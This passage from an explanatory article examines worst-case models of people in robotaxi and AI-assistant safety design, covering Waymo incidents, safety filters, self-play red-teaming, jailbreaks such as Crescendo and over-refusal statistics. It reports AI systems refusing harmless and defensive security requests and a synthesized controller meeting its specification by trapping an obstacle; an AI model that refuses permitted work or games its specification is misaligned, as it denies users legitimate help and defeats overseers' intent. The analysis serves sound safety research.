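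Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), people waited longer before crossing when some or all of the vehicles were automated. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an experiment in Leeds in which people were less likely to cross if they thought a vehicle was automated, and a Chinese survey in which people who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites research in which people expected driverless vehicles to yield more readily and took greater risks around them.

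Experience could explain much of this disagreement. In the crossing game, people know that the car will stop, but many participants had never seen such a car. Their early caution is therefore weak evidence against the theory, though a theory that applies only after people have learned how the car behaves is hard to test in a short experiment.

Delivery robots are a better counterexample, because people meet them in everyday life. During the field observations in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept its course. The robots honked or played a polite request to pass, much like the mild penalty that Camara and Fox suggest. Stepping around a small robot also delays a pedestrian very little, while waiting for a car can take half a minute. Culture may matter too. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies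 across countries* reports that people in some cultures don't exploit cooperative artificial agents in experimental games.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of sequential chicken with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps from tile to tile. A passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment. As the model predicts, people became more likely to yield as they got closer to the collision point.

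Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters, but this figure is a poor guide to who would win on a street. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushed the results towards an even split. In the model that best fit people's behaviour, a collision was only as bad as losing three seconds, presumably because people knew it wouldn't hurt them. In three runs, the passenger made an emergency stop because a participant was deliberately testing whether the vehicle would stop. Those participants said they would have been less aggressive without the safety operator. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it can't establish whether the threat of the vehicle not yielding made people give way more often.

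### People who set out to stop the vehicle

Some people stop driverless cars on purpose. In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel disabled Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, as Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non Profit* (2023) describes. The cones blocked the cars' sensors, so caution about people wasn't the direct cause of the stops. Researchers at UC Irvine (2022) found that even a box, bicycle or bin at the side of the road could make a driverless vehicle halt abruptly.

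In another San Francisco case, in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car couldn't drive on without endangering them, so its caution kept her stuck there until they left.

In a Japanese shopping mall, Brščić and colleagues saw children persistently block a robot's way, and some kicked or punched it. They built a statistical model of when such abuse was likely, and the robot used it to move away beforehand. This reduced the abuse in the mall, but a car boxed in by traffic has fewer ways to escape.

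Hostile people do exist, so a designer who excludes them from the model will sometimes be wrong. But a worst-case safety calculation assumes a pursuer who is trying to cause a collision, while the men in San Francisco wanted the car to stop. Always stopping protects everyone from such a pursuer, but it gives people like these men control of the vehicle. The passenger needed the men to leave or another way out, and a better safety proof wouldn't have provided either.

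Drivers exploit caution too. Robotaxi users in China interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said the cars drove too cautiously to compete for a lane and other drivers cut them off. One said that in Wuhan the robotaxi kept braking hard when other cars changed lanes or overtook.

Hard braking can cause rear-end crashes even when the driver behind is legally to blame. Suppose a robotaxi at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared because somebody pretends to step off the kerb. A driver 14 metres behind who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 hits the robotaxi at about 25 km/h. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 instead, the car behind stops with about 8 metres to spare. Rothenbücher and colleagues report that Google's test cars had five minor accidents in 200,000 miles in 2015. That was nearly ten times the national average for minor accidents, although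 the cars may not have been at fault. Five crashes are too few to show whether cautious driving was the reason.

### Stalled cars, blocked roads and recalls

Most of the well-known cases of stationary robotaxis, which news reports often describe as "frozen", had little to do with predicting what people might do. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents up to June 2026. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* covers the recall in November. The table combines their accounts with one from California Insider.

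| Date | What happened | Was caution about people the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Six Waymos stalled at a San Francisco motorway entrance. Other drivers moved traffic cones to get past. | Probably not. The cones seem a likelier cause. |
| December 2025 | Waymos stopped across San Francisco during a power cut. | No. At junctions, cars were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. |
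| March 2026 | Five Waymos blocked emergency crews responding to a mass shooting in Austin, according to officials. | Unclear. The officials' complaint was about the obstruction. |
| May 2026 | Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into floodwater. | No. The cars were not cautious enough about water. |
| May 2026 | Waymo suspended motorway service in four areas after a passenger said a car had driven through roadworks. | No. The car failed to keep out of a closed area. |
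| November 2026 | California banned Waymos from its motorways. Waymo then paused motorway service nationwide and issued a recall over closed lanes and junctions directed by hand. | No. The cars handled closures and human instructions badly. |

In one of the incidents behind the November ban, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. A human driver who had never seen this manoeuvre would probably have stayed behind the police, as Hogan did when first encountering one. The car has to understand what the officers want it to do, as well as treat them as possible obstacles.

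The list doesn't support the idea that robotaxis stall because of worst-case models of pedestrians. But it may understate the problems caution causes, because a car that hesitates for ten seconds at a crossing doesn't make the news. The incidents also show how much harm a stationary car can do. A robotaxi blocking an ambulance is passively safe but still delays the patient's care.

### More assertive driving

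Waymo has made its cars less timid. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo product manager Chris Ludwick said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expansion in San Francisco because cars that are too passive become disruptive. For example, the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery lorry, as many human drivers would.

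One passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown told Bindley that they now manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though sometimes uncomfortably close to other cars. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo after an illegal U-turn. Ludwick wouldn't comment on individual incidents, so it isn't clear that the change in policy caused the U-turn.

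Before Bindley's article appeared, Waymos had also failed to stop for people who had priority. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a test by Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post*, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop at a marked crossing in one week. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward movement. They may also keep going if the cars beside them don't yield.

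This works much like the learned limits on human behaviour. If the software predicts that somebody is just standing around, the car needn't stop for them, which keeps traffic moving. If the prediction is wrong, the pedestrian loses their legal right of way. Fowler objected that Waymo was putting its predictions above the law, and regulators who expect robotaxis to match a careful human driver would have reason to agree.

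Assertive driving also reduces the incentive to exploit the car, because a pedestrian who has seen Waymos drive through a crossing can't be sure the next one will stop. But that uncertainty affects everyone, including children and people who cross slowly, even though only some pedestrians would have exploited a more timid car. The CNN investigation found complaints in San Francisco of close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

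### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these incidents, Waymos crash much less often per mile than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the most independent comparison, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The other comparisons are Waymo's own. *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025), by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, summarises the company's journal study, and Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives later figures.

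| Who made the comparison | Basis | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, July 2026 | San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin | 68% for crashes serious enough to report to police, 81% for injury crashes |
| Waymo, journal study | 56.7 million miles | 92% for crashes that injure pedestrians, 82% for those that injure cyclists or motorcyclists, 85% for suspected serious injuries |
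| Waymo, company figure given to Bindley | 100 million miles | 91% for crashes with a serious injury or worse |
| Waymo, later figures | Its operations to the end of 2025 | 82% for injury crashes, 92% for crashes that injure pedestrians |

The institute found that Waymos had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. Its overall figures count crashes involving Waymos regardless of who was to blame, so they include reportable rear-end crashes. Any extra ones caused by cautious braking have therefore not cancelled out Waymo's overall advantage.

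Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question is not settled. The argument is strong for deaths, because American traffic has roughly one death per 100 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 37% chance of driving that far without a death. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and the insurers' institute and Waymo arrive at similar figures.

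Waymo's cars became more assertive during 2025, but the reduction in pedestrian injuries was 92% both in the journal study and in the figures to the end of that year. This is mildly reassuring, but the later figures probably include many of the miles already counted in the study, which would hide a recent change. None of the comparisons counts close calls, delays to other traffic or blocked ambulances, which are much of what people complain about.

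The mileage shows that driverless cars can work among pedestrians without freezing, but the cars can't be guarding against everything those pedestrians could do. The car at the crowded kerb could go no faster than 18 km/h if it had to allow for people walking into its path, whereas robotaxis pass people on pavements at ordinary city speeds. Their low crash rates depend partly on nearly all of those people staying on the pavement, and could rise if more people learned to step into the road.

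## Worst-case models of the user in AI assistants

A robotaxi's sensors can detect whether somebody is standing on the kerb or running towards the road, but a chatbot has little information about its users except what they type. Its replies can also contribute to harm that happens later, outside the conversation. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose protecting users with the kind of safety filter that engineers developed for robots and cars, including a worst-case model of the person.

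### A pursuit game played in words

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Suggesting a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. The chatbot therefore has to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child chooses one.

In a robot's pursuit game, the state consists of positions and speeds. For an AI assistant, the state is its internal state z, the numbers a neural network uses to represent the conversation so far. The assistant acts by replying, and the user acts by typing or by doing something outside the chat, such as buying a product. The *failure set* contains every internal state in which the assistant judges that the user may have suffered serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin.

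The designer also chooses a bound, Â(z), on what the user might do next given the conversation so far. It can include every possible action or only some. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that it could exclude reckless behaviour, where a user does something harmful even though the assistant's internal state indicates that they know the consequences. The bound would then cover a child who puts metal in a microwave without knowing the danger, but not an adult who knows it. The Isaacs recursion computes the safe set by assuming that a "virtual adversary" chooses the most harmful action in Â(z) at every turn.

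### What the filter guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac warn that an assistant that always played this game would be safe but "likely overcautious and unable to provide value to its users". They point out that if avoiding failures were enough, nobody would need to turn the system on. Their filter therefore leaves the ordinary assistant in control for as long as possible. As in a robot's safety filter, a *monitor* lets a reply through only if a cautious *fallback* could still keep the user safe afterwards. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a reply that passes.

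Their theorem states that a filtered assistant never enters the failure set, however its ordinary replies are produced, if three conditions hold:

- The conversation starts in a state from which the fallback would keep the user safe.
- The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed.
- The user never does anything outside the bound.

The reasoning is the same as for the robot that always keeps a braking manoeuvre available. The fallback needn't be good, but a weak one makes the filter intervene more often.

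The theorem covers only harm that the assistant can recognise. If a reply hurts somebody and nothing in the conversation reveals it, the internal state may stay outside the failure set. Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant explained how to make popcorn in a microwave, and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4 found potential for harm in the choice of bowl, the lack of venting and the cooking time. They present this as evidence that language models can recognise everyday hazards. But broadening the failure set to include every such possibility would make the filter block a lot of ordinary cooking advice.

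### When only a refusal passes

The microwave example also shows how the bound determines which replies are allowed. Suppose failure means a fire, and compare three replies to the child's request for each of three kinds of user.

| Reply | Child who follows advice | Child who may ignore advice | Adult who wants a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the popcorn in a bowl" | Possible fire | Possible fire | Possible fire |
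| "Use a microwave-safe bowl, never metal" | No fire | Possible fire | Possible fire, and the reply helps |
| Refusal | Possible fire if the child tries alone | Possible fire | Possible fire, without the reply's help |

The warning passes if the bound includes only the obedient child. But people can start fires without asking a chatbot, so no response passes if the bound includes all three users. The safe set is then empty, as it was for a slow robot chased across an open floor.

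Robot designers avoid that result by counting a stopped robot as safe. An assistant can do the equivalent by counting only harm that its reply contributed to, so a refusal always counts as safe. If the assistant also assumes that any user may misuse any answer, a refusal is the only reply that counts as safe, and the assistant freezes even though nearly everyone who asks just wants popcorn. Refusing can also be more dangerous than answering, just as stopping on a railway track can be more dangerous than moving. The obedient child, for example, would have been safer with the warning.

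In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a game of this kind. One model plays both sides, rewriting prompts to provoke harmful replies as the attacker and answering them as the defender. The researchers prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe according to the model that scores it. The proof assumes that a plain refusal, which is safe but unhelpful, scores zero, so the defender can always avoid losing by refusing.

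The defender could win by refusing everything, so half of the starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker also scores when it provokes a refusal of one. After self-play training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered about 95% of the harmless prompts in a test called XSTest, up from 92%. A rival training method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful replies but cut the share of harmless prompts answered from 92.4% to 0.4% on the Llama model and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model. Self-play did not make the Llama model fully secure. In one set of disguised harmful prompts, 21% still got through, down from 68% before training.

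### Filters built for language models

Bajcsy and Fisac later helped build a filter of the kind they had proposed. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that most guardrails for AI systems can only block an action, which doesn't help a car heading for an obstacle. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model trained to predict failures and choose actions that avoid them.

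In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car using written descriptions of the obstacles. With ReGuard, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% when GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, was given the same job. With a filter that had direct access to the simulator's state, the figure was 85.2%. A guardrail whose only response to danger was to stop had the lowest failure rate, because stopping ended the simulation, but the car reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail.

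ReGuard doesn't meet the theorem's second condition. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback then failed to recover, so it overestimated the fallback. ReGuard also has no virtual adversary. In one test, it advised a driver played by another language model with a fixed personality. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in advance, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who ignored anything that didn't sound urgent.

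*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability within a single reply. Its monitor estimates, word by word, whether the text is heading towards offensive language, and can steer it away instead of stopping the reply. The user supplies only the opening prompt, so this calculation has no opponent either.

A filter can also treat the AI as the adversary. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a way to limit the chance that an AI agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a protected file. The method uses logs of past actions to calculate the highest risk that any agent could cause using only the permitted actions. A filter that permits only halting always meets the limit, but Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". Their method starts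 with more actions permitted and removes them one at a time, giving priority to actions whose removal reduces risk most for the least loss of usefulness. In a file-system test, seven agents caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

This works partly because a file system responds to a delete command the same way no matter who sends it. The certificate does not cover surroundings that adapt to the agent's identity, as people often do.

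### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a model that rejects "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Over-refusal is a form of overconservatism, since it denies the user a useful answer without preventing any harm.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts. Two of those models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows Llama-3.3-70B's classifications for OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

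| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Much of this over-refusal therefore did not make the models safer. One refused prompt was a request for help creating a website for debate "with a focus on freedom of speech".

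Cybersecurity work suffers more. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from a competition in which college students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Models refused more often when users said they had permission. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect when prompts invoked legal authority.

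Models that work with speech can refuse harmless requests even more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests these models on harmless requests that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

The details of these refusals suggest that they don't come from a worst-case calculation. A planner that guarded against the worst user would treat two requests for the same information alike, however they were worded. It might disregard a claim of permission that it couldn't check, but the claim would give it no reason to be more cautious. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns stay fairly stable across generations of a model family, and they attribute this mainly to the training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Such over-refusal resembles the detours caused by poor prediction in Du Toit and Burdick's simulations. An assistant that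 better recognized what people were asking for could over-refuse less without becoming less safe.

The leading commercial models combine this training with separate classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5 model very rarely refused harmless prompts about user wellbeing, bias and its usage policy. But the classifiers were much stricter in biology and cybersecurity. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in those fields.

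Flagged requests to Fable 5 can also go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is a milder fallback than refusal. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The fallback is more like a car slowing down than stopping, although nobody has proved that the older model's answers are safe.

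Some of this caution is deliberate. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was more capable at cyberattacks, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. Anthropic also reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. This is similar to worst-case design, because many harmless users lose answers over what a few others might do. But the margin comes from tuning a classifier, so there is no proof of which users it protects against.

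### Speech has no top speed

A roboticist can rule out many of the places a pedestrian could be next by assuming that nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second. A comparable limit is hard to find for what a user might type next or do with the answer. One message can change the subject completely, and a user who has asked innocent questions for an hour can reveal a harmful purpose in the next sentence.

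*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a model stays safe against an adversary who can make only a limited number of character edits to a reference message at each turn, up to five in the main tests. Even against this limited adversary, the guarantees are weak over a long conversation. If the certified chance of staying safe is 95% per turn, multiplying across turns guarantees only 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty. The paper improves on these figures by making assumptions about how conversations develop. But a real attacker can rewrite the whole message. The certificate doesn't cover attacks such as Crescendo, which uses the meaning of its messages to lead a model towards harmful content over several turns.

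Leaving out rare users is also less reassuring than leaving out rare pedestrians, because an assistant with 100 million weekly users would have about 100 of any kind that makes up one in a million people.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) describes a filter meant to stop people becoming so attached to a chatbot that it displaces their human relationships. The filter has three models of how a user might respond, and permits a reply only if some continuation keeps the risk below a set limit under all three. Picano and Niyato model the user by limiting how quickly they are likely to change, rather than what they can type.

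In simulations with the longest planning horizon, tightening the limit from 20% to 2% reduced the share of conversations that ended in harm from 2.8% to zero, but also lowered the average helpfulness score from 0.68 to 0.58. With a short horizon and a 5% limit, no reply was admissible in 5.1% of turns. A simpler filter that always chose the most helpful admissible reply had none to choose from in 20.7% of turns, apparently because it let conversations reach states that were harder to recover from.

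The helpfulness score is a questionable measure of what was lost, because replies that encourage companionship score highest, and encouraging companionship is the behaviour most likely to cause the harm. The bound is also uncertain, because the filter's estimate of how fast people can change is partly a guess. Picano and Niyato took some rates from studies of real conversations, but they found no published figure for how often users become more attached after a neutral reply, so they set it at 6% per turn before adjusting for the type of user.

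## Whether worst-case treatment of people is the only sound choice

Picano and Niyato had to guess how quickly people become attached to a chatbot, because their filter covers only some of the ways a user might change. A filter that covered every possible user wouldn't need the guess. More generally, a model that allows for everything people might do can't omit a behaviour that matters. This may seem to show that a safety proof is sound only if it treats people as adversaries.

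### What researchers have asked for

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe AI system requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety and, "if feasible", to over-approximate these effects. That means including everything that could happen, and usually some things that couldn't. For people, they suggest nondeterministic models, which list possible behaviours. They doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate model of human behaviour that is also easy to inspect, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A person can at least read and check a list of possible behaviours.

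But Dalrymple and colleagues allow more than a bare list of possible behaviours. Each behaviour on the list may involve chance, and the guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm. They expect a self-driving car's models of other road users to be probabilistic. Their formal definition also lets a world model contain a set of probability distributions, which allows for models between a bare list and a single distribution. Suppose engineers know only that the man at the soda fountain steps backwards in between 0 and 0.5% of passes. A verifier can take the highest figure and certify that the chance of a collision is at most 0.5% per pass. A bare list corresponds to a range from 0 to 100%, so the verifier can't certify any bound below 100%.

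Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system is always uncertain about what a person is thinking, so it should have to keep people safe under "any conceivable human behavior". But their filter lets the designer exclude some human actions.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes over-approximate models of the environment as normal practice in verification. These models work well for device drivers, the programs that connect a computer to its hardware. Seshia and colleagues expect them to fail for a car in rush-hour traffic, because the verifier would report too many failures that could never happen.

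None of these authors claims that worst-case treatment of people is the only sound choice. That view is an inference from their premises, but there are good arguments for it.

### The case for leaving nothing out

A safety proof still holds if it over-approximates what people might do. If a robot is safe against every behaviour on a list, and real people do only things on the list, the robot is safe against real people. The designer needn't know which behaviours on the list are likely, or even possible. Ammann (2025), who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, makes this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* with a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is imprecise but can still be correct, which is what a safety proof requires.

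Estimates of how people behave can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Engineers might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. But if other drivers become more aggressive as they get used to such cars, the estimate no longer applies. A proof that already covered aggressive drivers would still hold.

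Long lists of possible behaviour also protect unusual people. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a filter which must account for unlikely as well as likely behaviour covers people who don't fit the main patterns in the training data. A probability threshold might exclude the movements of a wheelchair user who reverses out of a shop, because few people move that way.

Some people will also search for whatever the designer left out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing beforehand. An estimate that only one user in a million will do something is little reassurance if that user is trying to cause harm and can tell others how.

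A capable planner can find the same gaps without hostility. Suppose a model of the cafeteria wrongly excludes one human movement, which makes one path in a hundred look safe when it isn't. A robot choosing paths at random would take the dangerous one 1% of the time. If that path is also the shortest, a planner that picks the shortest permitted path will take it every time.

### A robot that meets its specification by parking

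A planner can make one of its own assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. If the obstacle may do anything, it can stay in the middle forever, and no controller can guarantee this. The designers therefore assume that the obstacle is another robot that keeps visiting the other two corners, so it will always leave the middle eventually.

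Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to slugs, a program that builds controllers from specifications. If the obstacle moves to the upper row, the resulting controller drives the robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there permanently, so the obstacle can never visit that corner again. The specification required the robot to keep visiting its own corners only if the obstacle kept visiting its corners, so the controller is formally correct.

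A delivery robot could exploit a progress proof in the same way. If the proof assumes that people eventually leave doorways, the robot could satisfy it by trapping somebody in one, which breaks the assumption. A fully adversarial model removes this loophole because it contains no favourable assumption to break, but the maze then has no solution.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but also require that the obstacle always be able to reach its corners. Their algorithm then finds a controller that waits for the obstacle to get out of the way before crossing. The added requirement does not change how fast computing time grows with the size of the problem. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) rules out controllers that succeed by making the assumption false, by requiring that the environment be able to make it true whatever the system does.

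The assumption that nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second meets this condition, because a robot can't stop people from walking slowly. The assumption that people in doorways will move on doesn't meet it, because a robot could pen them in. But the condition gives less protection with people than with obstacles in a maze, because a robot that honks may startle somebody into running even though they could have kept walking.

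### Every worst case leaves something out

A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies as safe is safe in every behaviour the model allows. A proof that covers pedestrians who move at up to 2 metres per second can be sound, and so can a proof that covers only pedestrians who stay on the pavement. The second proof's assumption may be false on a particular street, which would make the model wrong but leave the proof sound. An upper bound on a probability can also be sound. Soundness therefore can't determine which human actions the model should allow.

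A defender of the strong view could reply that the model must also be true, so it has to include everything real people do. But even the proofs that assume least about people don't cover all of that. The ground robots that Mitsch and colleagues verified are safe only against obstacles slower than a chosen top speed V. If V is 2 metres per second, which excludes people who are running, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 2.8 metres of clearance, given the braking and reaction time used earlier. If V is 12, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinters, the robot needs 13.8 metres, and the proof still doesn't cover a fast cyclist on a downhill path.

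The proofs also assume that the sensors have detected everyone in view. If a sensor misses one person in 100,000, the robot's safety depends on probability, however many human actions the proofs cover. Adding an action that happens once in a billion encounters would hardly reduce the total risk, but it might be enough to freeze the robot.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale. The top level has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A robot that moves among people can't meet that standard, since in some possible worlds pedestrians travel at the speed of sound. Anyone designing such a robot therefore has to exclude some possible worlds.

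In conversation, it is hard even to say what the list should contain. Ammann considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and doesn't think it promising for chatbots. In the discussion below *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation as long as an AI sends them fewer than N bits of information, but conceded that nobody knows a good value for N. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so if N were 1,000, a reply of ten ordinary sentences would reach the limit.

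Engineers who build controllers from specifications have long had to add assumptions about the environment. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, write that many specifications, as first written, can't be met by any controller, often because the designer has assumed too little. Their algorithm works out how the environment could make any controller fail and proposes assumptions that would rule this out.

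*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes a similar method, which excludes as few of the environment's moves as it can. In one example, a system has to grant requests, but a user can block it forever by constantly sending a cancel signal. The system can work if we assume that a user who is still waiting for an answer eventually stops cancelling. Assuming that nobody ever cancels would also work, but it would rule out a normal use of the signal. Methods like these calculate what people would have to do for the design to work, but only observation can establish whether people do it.

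### Why covering more actions never frees the robot

A designer who adds to the list of allowed human actions so that it leaves less out can never enlarge the safe set, and often shrinks it. This follows from the definition that Bajcsy and Fisac use, in which a state is safe if the robot has some policy that avoids failure against every human policy within the bound.

Let A and B be two sets of allowed actions, where B contains A, and let S(A) and S(B) be the corresponding safe sets.

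1. Take any state in S(B). From there, the robot has a policy that avoids failure against every human policy that uses only actions in B.
2. Every human policy that uses only actions in A also uses only actions in B.
3. The robot's policy therefore avoids failure against all of those as well, so the state is also in S(A).

Every state in S(B) is therefore in S(A), so S(B) can't be larger. Likewise, any move that passes an exact safety filter for B also passes one for A, so a robot never gains a permitted move when its designer adds human actions to the list.

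The proof doesn't determine how much the safe set shrinks. Letting a pursuer stand still as well as chase the robot leaves the set unchanged, because standing still doesn't help the pursuer, but letting the pursuer move faster can shrink it a lot. In the chase on an open floor, the robot needed a head start of 5.5 metres to stay safe for ten seconds from a person who could move at 1.5 metres per second. If the person can move at 2 metres per second, the robot needs 10.5 metres.

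The safety proof is sound under either extreme assumption about how people move. If it assumes they only stand still, the robot can drive almost anywhere, but the proof is worthless in a real crowd. If it assumes they can move at any speed, a robot on an open floor is never safe.

A designer can also keep a long list of things people might do and ask for a weaker guarantee by counting fewer outcomes as failures. A robot that can avoid every failure in a set can also avoid every failure in a smaller part of that set, so this change can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. Passive safety, for example, doesn't count a collision as a failure if the robot is stationary.

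### What maximin does to a traveller

Decision theorists call the rule behind LaValle's bounced-cheque example *maximin*. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that it would make a New Yorker turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi adds that somebody who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

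Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only where choosing the best average outcome would lead to much the same ones. Where the two rules lead to very different choices, he thinks maximin is always the unreasonable one.

The comparison with robots is imperfect because the traveller risks only their own life and can look up how often planes crash, whereas a robot's designer puts other people at risk and may have poor data about them. That is a good reason to demand more evidence and accept less risk, but a society that guarded against everything people might do would also have to ban human drivers.

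### Where the risk goes

A robotaxi that never leaves the depot can't run anyone over, but the people it would have carried still have to travel. If they drive themselves, their own cars put people at risk instead.

In the comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or 19 for every 100 that humans would have had. Suppose Waymo adopted a stricter model of pedestrians that halved this to 9.5, but also made the cars so slow that a share q of passengers went back to driving. The total would be

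9.5 × (1 − q) + 100 × q

If a quarter of passengers went back to driving, there would be about 32 injury crashes instead of 19. The stricter model would cause more injuries than it prevented if more than about 10.5% of passengers switched. Even a robotaxi that never had an injury crash would lead to more injury crashes overall if it lost more than 19% of its passengers to driving. The assumption that the stricter model halves crashes also favours that model, since caution about pedestrians doesn't stop drivers from hitting a Waymo from behind.

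The result depends on how passengers would otherwise travel. If they took the train, which is much safer than driving, the stricter model might reduce injuries. Fairness also matters, because a pedestrian who never rides in robotaxis may not accept extra danger so that passengers can travel more safely. And a company could use this argument to excuse almost any shortcut, so it should have to show what transport its passengers would use instead.

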